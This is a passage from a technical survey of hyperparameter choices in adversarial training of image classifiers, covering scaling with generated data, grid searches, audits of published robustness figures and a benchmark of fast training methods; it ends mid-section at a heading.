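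Pang and colleagues had found that a batch size of 128 was best on CIFAR-10 alone. With five million generated images, the best batch size was 2,048, the largest tested, which reached 65.50% compared with 63.90% for 128. CutMix had helped weight averaging without extra data, but it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by half a point with a million generated images. In TRADES, penalty weights of 5 to 8 gave nearly the same robustness, so 5 could be chosen because it had the highest clean accuracy in that range.

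A similar shift occurs in certified training, which aims for robustness that can be proved mathematically. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that networks trained with generated images did better without dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, and with different learning-rate schedules. Longer training also helped most with generated images.

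### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on network size and data. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. Each network saw nearly every image only once. They then fitted this formula to the test loss, which combined clean and attacked performance:

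$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. B and E depend on image quality, and the fit determines the other constants. With good images, the formula implies that the best way to use ten times as much compute is to train a network about three times as large on slightly more than three times as many images.

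By this standard, the best earlier network, with 267 million weights and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. Their best network used 500 million training samples and reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. They couldn't use one recipe for all sizes, because the best learning rate in preliminary runs fell from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million.

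The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the largest run. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

A small human study found a similar limit. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Their average accuracy would be 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly. The researchers used these answers and GPT-4's to judge that 727 of the misclassified images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some of those showed a different one. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. Early tests suggested that attacks during training also create such images, which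 supports the view that robust overfitting comes partly from wrong labels.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis of RobustBench scores 75.28%, up from the earlier 73.71%. Stronger models may exist, because the newest CIFAR-10 model there dates from 2024 and the leaderboard covers only models that researchers submit. The analysis also covers 30 ImageNet models, but their scores aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10 because they use a smaller budget of 4/255.

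## Grid searches over several settings at once

When Wang, Pang and colleagues added generated images to the training data, the best batch size and training length changed. A search that changes one setting at a time can miss such dependencies. A grid search avoids this by training a network with every combination of the chosen values, but it takes much more computation.

### What changing one setting at a time misses

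The table gives invented robust accuracies for four networks, all tested with the same attack.

| | Mixing ratio 0.5 | Mixing ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ε of 4/255 | 40% | 38% |
| Training ε of 8/255 | 37% | 50% |

A researcher who starts with a ratio of 0.5 and an ε of 4/255 finds that raising either setting alone makes the network less robust, and so keeps the starting values. Raising both together would have reached 50%. If f is the robust accuracy for settings a and b, the interaction between them is

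$$I = f(a_2,b_2)-f(a_2,b_1)-f(a_1,b_2)+f(a_1,b_1)$$

The interaction between two settings is zero when their effects add up. Here it is 50 − 37 − 38 + 40 = 15 points. In the ImageNet experiments on mixing, the interaction between the ratio and the number of attack steps (5 or 30) was larger, at 17.6 points in magnitude. Finding interactions takes many runs. A full grid over five settings with three values each needs 243 runs, compared with 11 for changing one setting at a time.

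In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) tuned the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size both separately and together, but only for networks with ordinary training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their joint search chose a learning rate of 0.13 and a weight decay of 0.00002, which gave 51% accuracy on adversarial examples made with other networks. With the other settings at their usual values, a learning rate close to 0.13 gave 0%, and the lower weight decay gave about 17%.

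A fairer comparison for the joint search is the best single change, which was lowering the learning rate to 0.0002. That alone already gave 49% accuracy on those examples, but only 15% under Square Attack, compared with 30% after the joint search. So the joint search helped mainly because the network had to resist both attacks. An adversarially trained network was still more robust than the tuned one, by 18 points on those examples and 38 points under Square Attack.

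### Fifty combinations of ratio and ε

In 2019, Duesterwald and colleagues trained networks with ten mixing ratios, from 0.1 to 1.0, and five values of ε. They ran each of the 50 combinations ten times and averaged the results. They used LeNet-5, a small early network, for MNIST and ResNet-32 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Training lasted 83 epochs. They tested every network against PGD with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (about 8/255) on SVHN, regardless of the ε used in training.

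Robustness tended to rise with both the ratio and ε up to a point, then fell sharply when both were high. The drop ran diagonally across the grid, which suggests the largest workable ε depends on the ratio. On SVHN, robustness also had several separate peaks and valleys. Duesterwald and colleagues blamed the drop on the size of their networks, since other researchers had trained a wider ResNet on SVHN with a ratio of 1.0 and an ε of 0.047.

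They then compared three ways of searching a finer grid of 30 × 30 points: grid search over evenly spaced points, random search, and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next. Random search did best with very few trials and TPE with more, but all three came close to their best result after about 50 trials. The table shows what grid search found with 50 trials, with and without a limit on the loss of clean accuracy.

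| Data | Limit on clean accuracy loss | Ratio | ε | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 | 0.49 | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 92.7% | 98.01% |
| SVHN | None | 0.48 | 0.049 | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 38.3% | 85.6% |

The exact values need caution, because none of these four ratios is among the ten in the original experiment. Duesterwald and colleagues used cubic interpolation to draw a smooth surface through their measurements. The best settings probably come from that surface, which can have peaks that no trained network would reproduce. The ε of 0.49 on MNIST is also misleading. The attack took at most 40 steps of 0.01, so starting from the clean image, it could change a pixel by no more than 0.4.

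The results at low ratios on SVHN are more doubtful. Duesterwald and colleagues tested only with PGD, so gradient masking may have inflated the scores at ratios of 0.48 and 0.22. Networks trained on a mixture can pass PGD tests and still fail AutoAttack, as some did on CIFAR-10. The grid is good evidence that the two settings interact and that the best combination differs between datasets, but it doesn't justify copying the values that scored best.

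### Choosing settings under a limit on lost accuracy

The search with a limit solves a constrained problem. If R is robust accuracy, C is clean accuracy, C₀ is the clean accuracy of an ordinary network and β is the largest acceptable loss, the task is

$$\max_{r,\,\varepsilon}\; R(r,\varepsilon)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(r,\varepsilon) > C_0-\beta$$

On SVHN, the ordinary network had 99.3% clean accuracy, so limiting the loss to 14 points requires more than 85.3%. The most robust combination has only 70.9% and fails this test. The most robust one that passes has a ratio of 0.22, an ε of 0.032 and 85.6% clean accuracy. Compared with the first combination, it loses 1.7 points of robust accuracy and gains 14.7 points of clean accuracy. Its ratio is less than half as large and its ε is about a third smaller, so it lies in a different region of the grid.

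Grid search and random search can apply the limit by rejecting every combination that breaks it. Duesterwald and colleagues ran TPE without the limit and afterwards removed the results that broke it. Under very tight limits, random search and TPE sometimes found no acceptable combination, so the researchers recommended repeating the search several times.

The result also depends on C₀. On MNIST, the ordinary network had 99.8% clean accuracy, so a limit of 1.6 points requires more than 98.2%. The chosen combination has 98.01% and should have failed. Perhaps the search applied the limit to validation images, where accuracy may have been slightly different. The choice of baseline matters far more on ImageNet, where Bunzel found that robust models average 8.5 points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same design, but 17.9 points less than the best ordinary network. With a limit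 of 10 points, the average robust model would pass under the first baseline and fail under the second.

### Separate settings for clean and adversarial training

In a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, Mendes and colleagues built a grid of 19,208 configurations. It covers ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Most runs used ordinary training followed by adversarial training.

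| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, in each phase | 0.1, 0.01 |
| Momentum, in each phase | 0.9, 0.99 on ImageNet; 0, 0.9 elsewhere |
| Batch size, in each phase | 256, 512 on ImageNet; 128, 256 elsewhere |
| Attack step size | 0.01, 0.001 |
| Share of training that is adversarial | 0, 30%, 50%, 70%, 100% |
| Mixing ratio in the adversarial phase | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Attack steps | 1 (FGSM), 5, 10, 20 |
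| Epochs | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |

If both phases share the learning rate, momentum and batch size, there are 320 combinations for each budget, number of attack steps and training length. Using separate values for each phase raises this to 2,560. Mendes and colleagues reported that separate values reduced clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%. But when they compared the best shared settings with the best separate ones, the geometric mean of the reductions was only 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error.

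The larger figures are the biggest gains from any starting point, including bad ones. Suppose shared settings A and B give errors of 40% and 80%, and new values for the adversarial phase lower these to 38% and 44%. These are relative reductions of 5% for A and 45% for B, so "up to 45%" is true. But anyone who had tuned the shared settings would have chosen A and would gain only 5%, or two percentage points. The larger figures matter to someone who has to start from a network already trained with unsuitable settings.

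Part of the smaller gain may be luck. The separate settings include all the shared ones, so their best result can never be worse. There are also eight times as many results to choose from, and because the results are noisy, the best of them tends to look better even if the extra freedom doesn't help. But in the ten largest gains, the better networks consistently used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. The gains also depended on the perturbation budget. On SVHN, a tenth of the starting points improved clean error by at least 50% at 4/255 and by at least 65% at 8/255.

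The grid is coarse, with learning rates a factor of ten apart. Runs of at most 16 epochs can show which settings make fast early progress, but not which ones cause robust overfitting later. The smaller attack step size may also be too small. With the usual sign steps on pixel values from 0 to 1, 20 steps of 0.001 can change a pixel by only about 5/255, which is less than the budgets of 8/255 and 12/255 used on CIFAR-10.

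### Cheap attacks as stand-ins for expensive ones

The training attack accounts for much of the computation, so Mendes and colleagues tested whether faster attacks could identify good settings for PGD-20 training. On ImageNet, replacing PGD-20 with FGSM cut training time by 54% in the median configuration. PGD-5 cut it by 42% and PGD-10 by 28%.

They then measured how closely the errors after training with faster attacks matched the errors after PGD-20 training with the same settings. On ImageNet, the correlation was above 0.95 for every attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was always above 0.80 for PGD-5 and PGD-10, and usually above 0.90. For FGSM, it stayed above 0.90 on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it was only about 0.70 at 4/255 and fell as low as 0.53 at the larger budget, where one-step training is more likely to collapse. Even a high correlation may mostly reflect agreement about which settings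 perform badly, while a search needs the right order among the best few.

To make use of the runs that need less computation, Mendes and colleagues extended taKG, a search program that selects which settings to try next and how much computation to use for each trial. taKG normally saves time by training for fewer epochs or on less data, and the extended version can also use fewer attack steps. They searched for the settings with the lowest average of clean and adversarial error. The table shows how many times faster the extended version reached the same final quality as other methods.

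| Compared with | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| taKG with only the number of epochs varying | 2.1 | 1.28 |
| HyperBand, which stops weak configurations early | 3.7 | 1.97 |
| Bayesian optimisation with full-length runs only | 5.4 | 2.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the extended version took 22 hours, about 1.5 times faster than the 32 hours for taKG when it varied only the epochs. Varying only the attack steps worked less well than varying only the epochs, so attacks with fewer steps can supplement short runs but not replace them. The 2.1-fold time saving came on SVHN, where the attacks with fewer steps correlated worst with PGD-20. The program could use PGD-5 or PGD-10 when FGSM was unreliable, which may be why it still saved so much time. All these times come from replaying the stored grid, and a search over a finer range of values might save more or less.

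FGSM is a much safer stand-in for PGD when fine-tuning a model that has already been adversarially trained, at least in the case tested by *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025). On a Swin transformer, FGSM took a quarter of the time of PGD-7 and lost on average only 0.39 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. At 16/255, fine-tuning the whole network with FGSM collapsed on one dataset, but training only the last layer stayed stable even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi compared final accuracy, not rankings of settings, but with losses as small as those at 4/255 and 8/255, a search using FGSM is unlikely to pick much worse settings than one using PGD-7.

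Another shortcut is to test each candidate with an attack that takes less compute, but the evidence on this conflicts. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.998 between FGSM and PGD accuracy across 6,466 adversarially trained network designs. But in *A3D* (2022), a search that chose designs by FGSM accuracy reached 41.6% accuracy under a stronger attack, compared with 49.4% for a search guided by that attack. Agreement between FGSM and PGD is also weak evidence of accuracy under AutoAttack. For one method of one-step training, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Choosing between the leading candidates therefore requires a stronger attack.

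### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent searches still use fewer or shorter adversarial runs to save compute. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes a grid of 32 runs per dataset for ordinary training, cut to as few as 12 for PGD-10 training because it is computationally demanding. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a two-stage search for a robust training method that is also computationally demanding. The first stage trained each configuration for 25 epochs with ordinary training and only 3 with the robust method. The ten configurations with the best adversarial validation accuracy advanced to the second stage. Three epochs can rule out settings that fail immediately, but not those that fail later. A grid with widely spaced values can also miss a failure. *SORA* reports that a one-step method called MultiGrad had 36.65% accuracy under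 PGD-10 when trained with a budget of 12/255 and 0.00% with 16/255.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the broadest recent search, compares 40 pretrained networks, two losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, for 1,440 configurations in all. Each configuration had 140 minutes of computing time for tuning its own learning rates and weight decay, and the tests included AutoAttack. The choices interacted here too. The advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training grew with network size, but the two losses did about equally well on attention-based networks. Large networks got fewer trials in the same computing time, so poorer tuning may have held some of them back.

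That search also tested two faster substitutes for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning: training only the last layer and full fine-tuning for five epochs. Training only the last layer better predicted the 50-epoch results. But under both substitutes, the top three networks had already had adversarial training, and no such network ranked higher than ninth after 50 epochs. Keeping only the top three from either substitute would have discarded the network that ranked first after 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining. The search also fixed the training budget at 4/255 and the TRADES penalty weight at 1, the bottom of the range that Zhang and colleagues recommended, and it did not vary the mixing ratio.

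## Audits and re-implementations of published methods

When a paper reports that its method is more robust than an older one, the two networks often differ in more than the method. They may also have been trained with different learning rates or stopping points, or tested with different attacks. Audits can separate these causes. If a stronger attack lowers the published network's accuracy, the original test was too weak. Retraining with the same method but other settings shows whether the settings contributed to the published result.

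### Re-testing published networks

In a 2020 audit, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest networks that other researchers had released. They retrained a network, using its original code, only when they couldn't get the trained one. Of the 49 networks without random components, eight had a robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points below the published figure. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

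| Training method | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 53.42% | 4.6 |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 3.4 |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| Repeated batches (Shafahi and colleagues) | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.7 |
| FGSM with random start (Wong and colleagues) | 46.06% | 43.21% | 2.9 |
| Feature scattering, a 2019 method | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 |
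| Bilateral adversarial training, a 2019 method | 66.9% | 26.93% | 40.0 |

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Seven of them had a higher published robust accuracy than the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues but a lower one under AutoAttack. The first five networks in the table lost 3 to 5 points each, and their order hardly changed. The last two had looked the most robust in the table but turned out to be the least robust.

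Part of the difference comes from how the test attack sets its step size. Ordinary PGD keeps the step size fixed. AutoAttack's version starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

The choice of loss mattered more than the switch from a fixed to a self-adjusting step size. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step PGD attack with cross-entropy loss. The version that adjusts its step size lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss, and to 48.53% with a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs.

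A re-test can show that a published figure is too high. Showing that poor training settings held a method back requires training it again, because a re-test uses the same weights.

### What the neglected settings are worth

Pang and colleagues did this in 2020, after comparing the recipes of 21 papers. Initial learning rates in those papers ranged from 0.01 to 0.3. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. These values look similar, but they had a large effect on wide residual networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10:

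| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 (wider) | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 (wider) | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 (wider) | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

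On the first network, the lowest weight decay reduced accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD-10 and almost 6 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so anyone who tuned weight decay on clean images would have missed the problem. Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, but they started at 0.0005 and increased it by factors of ten, so they didn't test the other two values in common use.

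Networks with a low weight decay learned faster at first and began to lose robustness earlier. Pang and colleagues therefore tried lowering the learning rate at epoch 40 instead of 100, just before the decline began. The networks with low weight decay then matched the clean accuracy of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust, so early overfitting can't fully explain the difference in robustness.

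Two widely copied set-ups differ in several settings. The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002, a Gaussian random start and evaluation mode for batch normalisation during the attack. Rice and colleagues' code uses a weight decay of 0.0005, a uniform random start and training mode. Pang and colleagues attribute a gap of about 5 percentage points in robust accuracy to these differences. Weight decay probably causes most of the gap, since increasing it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 with no other change raised PGD-10 accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

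The other settings that they tested varied in importance:

- **Batch size.** With a learning rate of 0.1, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 cut the PGD-10 accuracy of WRN-34-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion, to 0.4, brought it back to 55.49%. Most of the damage therefore came from leaving the learning rate unchanged.
- **Optimiser.** On a ResNet-18, the Adam optimiser gave 44.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% for stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Pang and colleagues tried Adam with only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, so the result doesn't rule out better settings for it.
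- **Normalisation mode.** Across six network designs, using evaluation mode during the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. AutoAttack accuracy moved by at most 0.34 points in either direction.
- **Label smoothing.** A moderate amount raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

The best weight decay depends on the network. With several less common activation functions, 0.0005 gave much worse results, and Pang and colleagues had to use 0.00005. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also helped less with faster training methods. It added 1.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM with a random start and 1.4 for the repeated-batch method of Shafahi and colleagues, compared with 3.5 for PGD training on the same network.

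### How much of the TRADES gain belongs to TRADES

The published robust accuracy of TRADES was 9.4 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the gap was still 9.0 points, so weak testing explains almost none of the original gap.

Pang and colleagues retrained both methods on the same network, WRN-34-10, with the same budget and normalisation mode. These are the AutoAttack results:

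| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES scores 2.2 points higher than PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 1.6 points higher with 0.0005. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 3.5 points for PGD training and 2.9 for TRADES, more than changing the method does. If one group trained a PGD network with 0.0005 and compared it with another group's TRADES network trained with 0.0002, PGD would appear to be better by 1.3 points.

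About seven of the nine points in the original TRADES comparison seem to come from the rest of the training recipe, including early stopping, which is a strong baseline by itself. This estimate is rough because the original networks weren't quite identical. The advantage of TRADES also depends on network size, and was less than half a point on a ResNet-18 with the higher weight decay.

Retraining with the new weight decay also moved TRADES up the rankings. Pang and colleagues wrote that its AutoAttack accuracy improved by about 4 points, though their individual comparisons on wide networks show gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points. The best retrained network at 8/255 reached 54.39%, higher than every CIFAR-10 method on the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra data. The previous top three scored 53.74%, 53.51% and 53.42%, so the choice of weight decay could easily have decided their order.

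### Adversarial logit pairing

In some cases, both the training and the testing were inadequate. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. Logits are a network's raw output scores, before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty makes the logits for a clean image x and its perturbed version x̃ more alike:

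$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

J is the ordinary loss on the mixed batch, m is the number of image pairs and λ is the penalty weight. On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% robust accuracy with the penalty and 3.9% without it. They took the worst result from a set of targeted attacks, none of which used more than ten steps.

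Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 PGD steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it predicted the wrong class chosen by the attacker 98.6% of the time. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code had already lowered accuracy considerably. Plots showed that the loss surface around some images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to find an adversarial example, but it still found one.

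Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for that model but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in their own paper came from other models they hadn't released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released model was trained on clean examples with the penalty, while Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining the penalty with mixed training. The refutation therefore didn't settle whether the recommended version worked.

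Mosbach and colleagues trained that version themselves on smaller datasets. They attacked each network with 400 steps from 100 random starts, at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Data | Training images | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Half perturbed | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All perturbed | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half perturbed | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All perturbed | 16.3% | 16.5% |

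Logit pairing added 3 to 4 percentage points to training on a mix of clean and perturbed images, and almost nothing to training on perturbed images alone. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% under a ten-step attack to 3.6% under a stronger one.

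Xie and Yuille then re-implemented the method on full ImageNet and reached 23.0% accuracy under PGD-2000, a much stronger test than the original one. To find out why their version did so much better, they started with settings close to those of Kannan and colleagues and changed them step by step. The starting version scored 38.1% under PGD-10 but 2.1% under PGD-2000, which agrees with the refutation. PGD-2000 accuracy stayed between 0.7% and 3.3% as they changed the learning-rate schedule, optimiser, random start, number of processors and network. The last change, from 10 attack steps in training to 30, raised it from 3.3% to 23.0%.

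This final change raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 47.3% to 48.8%. Kannan and colleagues therefore couldn't have learned from a ten-step test that their training attack was too weak. But the experiment doesn't prove that 30 steps would have been enough with the original settings, because Xie and Yuille increased the number of steps only after making the other changes.

Logit pairing also contributed little to the stronger result. With the same 30-step recipe, mixed training without the pairing penalty reached 20.9%, so pairing added 2.1 points, about as much as Mosbach and colleagues found. When clean and perturbed images had separate batch normalisation layers, pairing lowered PGD-2000 accuracy from 38.3% to 35.3%.

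Pairing made almost no difference with ten-step training, which the original paper also used. Under PGD-2000, Xie and Yuille's networks scored 3.3% with pairing and 3.2% without it. None of their comparisons showed a gain close to the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues had reported.

### Twenty-one methods in one codebase

Retraining a method usually means adapting someone else's code, which can introduce new differences. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, instead rewrote 21 training procedures in a single codebase. Most are one-step methods, with PGD training included for comparison. On CIFAR-10, they used every procedure to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.1. They did not allow extra training data. They ran each procedure with three random seeds, which determine the initial weights, the order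 of the images and other random choices. From each run, they kept the model from the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three runs for nine of the procedures. NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, LIET removes label information during training, and ELLE encourages a loss that is nearly linear around each image.

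| Training | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05 ± 0.34% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 55.33 ± 0.14% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 56.69 ± 0.18% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 53.57 ± 0.44% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 53.64 ± 0.25% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
| PGD without weight averaging | 48.35 ± 0.18% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s |
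| FGSM with random start | 49.15 ± 5.09% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM from the clean image | 42.99 ± 0.33% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 50.74 ± 3.46% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |

Weight averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training and almost no training time. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, but they report PGD training both with and without it. The choice of baseline affects their conclusion that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, fourteen one-step methods beat PGD training without averaging. None beat it with averaging, although NuAT came within 0.4 points in 42% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET beat averaged PGD training by 0.11 points, too small a difference to be meaningful with three runs.

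Pan and Yao's version without averaging also looks weak compared with other published work. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack, 4.2 points higher, also without averaging and with the same type of network, batch size and weight decay. The benchmark's smooth learning-rate schedule is one likely cause, since such schedules lowered peak robustness in Rice and colleagues' experiments. If so, averaging partly made up for a schedule that doesn't suit PGD training, and it would add less than 6.2 points to a better recipe.

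### What a single run can show

ELLE's standard deviation of 25.27 points almost certainly means that one of its three runs failed. If two runs scored the same, the third would differ from them by √3 times the standard deviation, or about 44 points. That would put two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

The same calculation for the other attacks gives the failed network about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under PGD-50, compared with 53% and 52% for the other two networks. Researchers who reported one run and tested it only with PGD-10 could have published the failed network without anyone noticing. The benchmark's selection rule also uses PGD-10, and it didn't reject this network.

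FGSM with a random start is less extreme but still unpredictable, because one-step training can collapse at a different time in each run. Its standard deviation over three runs is 5.33 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 30% to 56%, which includes the result of every stable method in the table.

Multi-step training varies much less from run to run. Five TRADES runs by Pang and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.10 points at one budget and 0.24 at a nearly identical one. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points over five runs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), which uses data with very uneven class sizes, reports 0.15 points under PGD.

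*RobustBench* (2020) describes running AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four finished models. The results barely changed, so randomness in the test adds little variation, and large differences between seeds come from training.

For a stable method, one run can be enough to establish a large gain. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. A gain of 2 points is then very unlikely to be luck, while a gain of 0.3 points could easily be. For an unstable method, one run gives little information about how often training fails. Even if a third of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time.

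Certified robustness, meaning robustness that can be proven, can vary widely across random seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. Training several networks and publishing the best one doesn't solve the problem. The paper cites a 2023 study of ordinary accuracy in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second.

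### When every method gets the same recipe

Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method gets them, but this holds only if every method gains equally. Pang and colleagues' weight-decay experiments give reason to doubt that, since the same change improved PGD training three times as much as FGSM training with a random start. A shared recipe removes accidental differences between papers, but it favours methods that happen to suit it.

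One example is the amount of label smoothing, which the benchmark sets to 0.4. On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD, Pang and colleagues found that AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.51% without smoothing to 49.24% at 0.3, then fell back to 48.83% at 0.4. Whether one-step methods have the same optimum is unknown.

NuAT's results show how hard it can be to tell a bad method from a badly tuned one. NuAT ranked second of the 21 procedures on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 14.41% and 10.20% respectively under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training beat it on both. Pan and Yao treat this as instability in the method. It could also mean that NuAT's penalty weight needs a different value for each dataset, and they describe no separate search for such settings. GAT, which also adds a penalty, beat N-FGSM by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 but lost to it by 7.5 on Tiny ImageNet. These reversals also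 weaken their claim that the rankings broadly carry over between datasets.

Because of the shared stopping rule, some of the scores measure a network from early in training rather than the final one. Plain FGSM training usually ends with no robustness at this budget, but it scored 37.28% because the benchmark kept the network from an early epoch. That network's clean accuracy was only 69.17%.

A common codebase still clearly helps in evaluating new methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* describes a test in the benchmark's released code that changed only the attack step, so any difference from ordinary FGSM training can't come from the schedule or the averaging. It also notes that the benchmark's strongest one-step methods all start the attack away from the clean image and penalise differences between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the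 attacked image. That pattern would have been hard to see across separate papers with different recipes.

The alternative is to tune every method. *SORA* used each competing method's published settings on established datasets and searched for new ones on most of the others. It reports spending at least as much time on the search for many of these methods as for its own. Tuning each method is fairer to those that need unusual settings, but readers have to trust that the effort was equal. *SORA* also argues for counting tuning time when comparing methods, since a fast method that needs a long search loses its advantage over PGD. In Pan and Yao's timings, LIET trained 2.7 times as fast as averaged PGD, so a search of three LIET runs would take longer than one PGD run with settings that already work.

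## Recipes moved to other architectures and kinds of data

Researchers often take a recipe that worked on one network or dataset and use it on another. Published accounts describe real failures and repairs, but they can't show how often recipes fail, because researchers write little about recipes that work in a new setting and seldom publish failed runs they can't repair. The published failures often come from researchers who are proposing a replacement. In most accounts, the researchers also changed several things at once, so the cause of a failure is uncertain.

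### The usual transformer recipe

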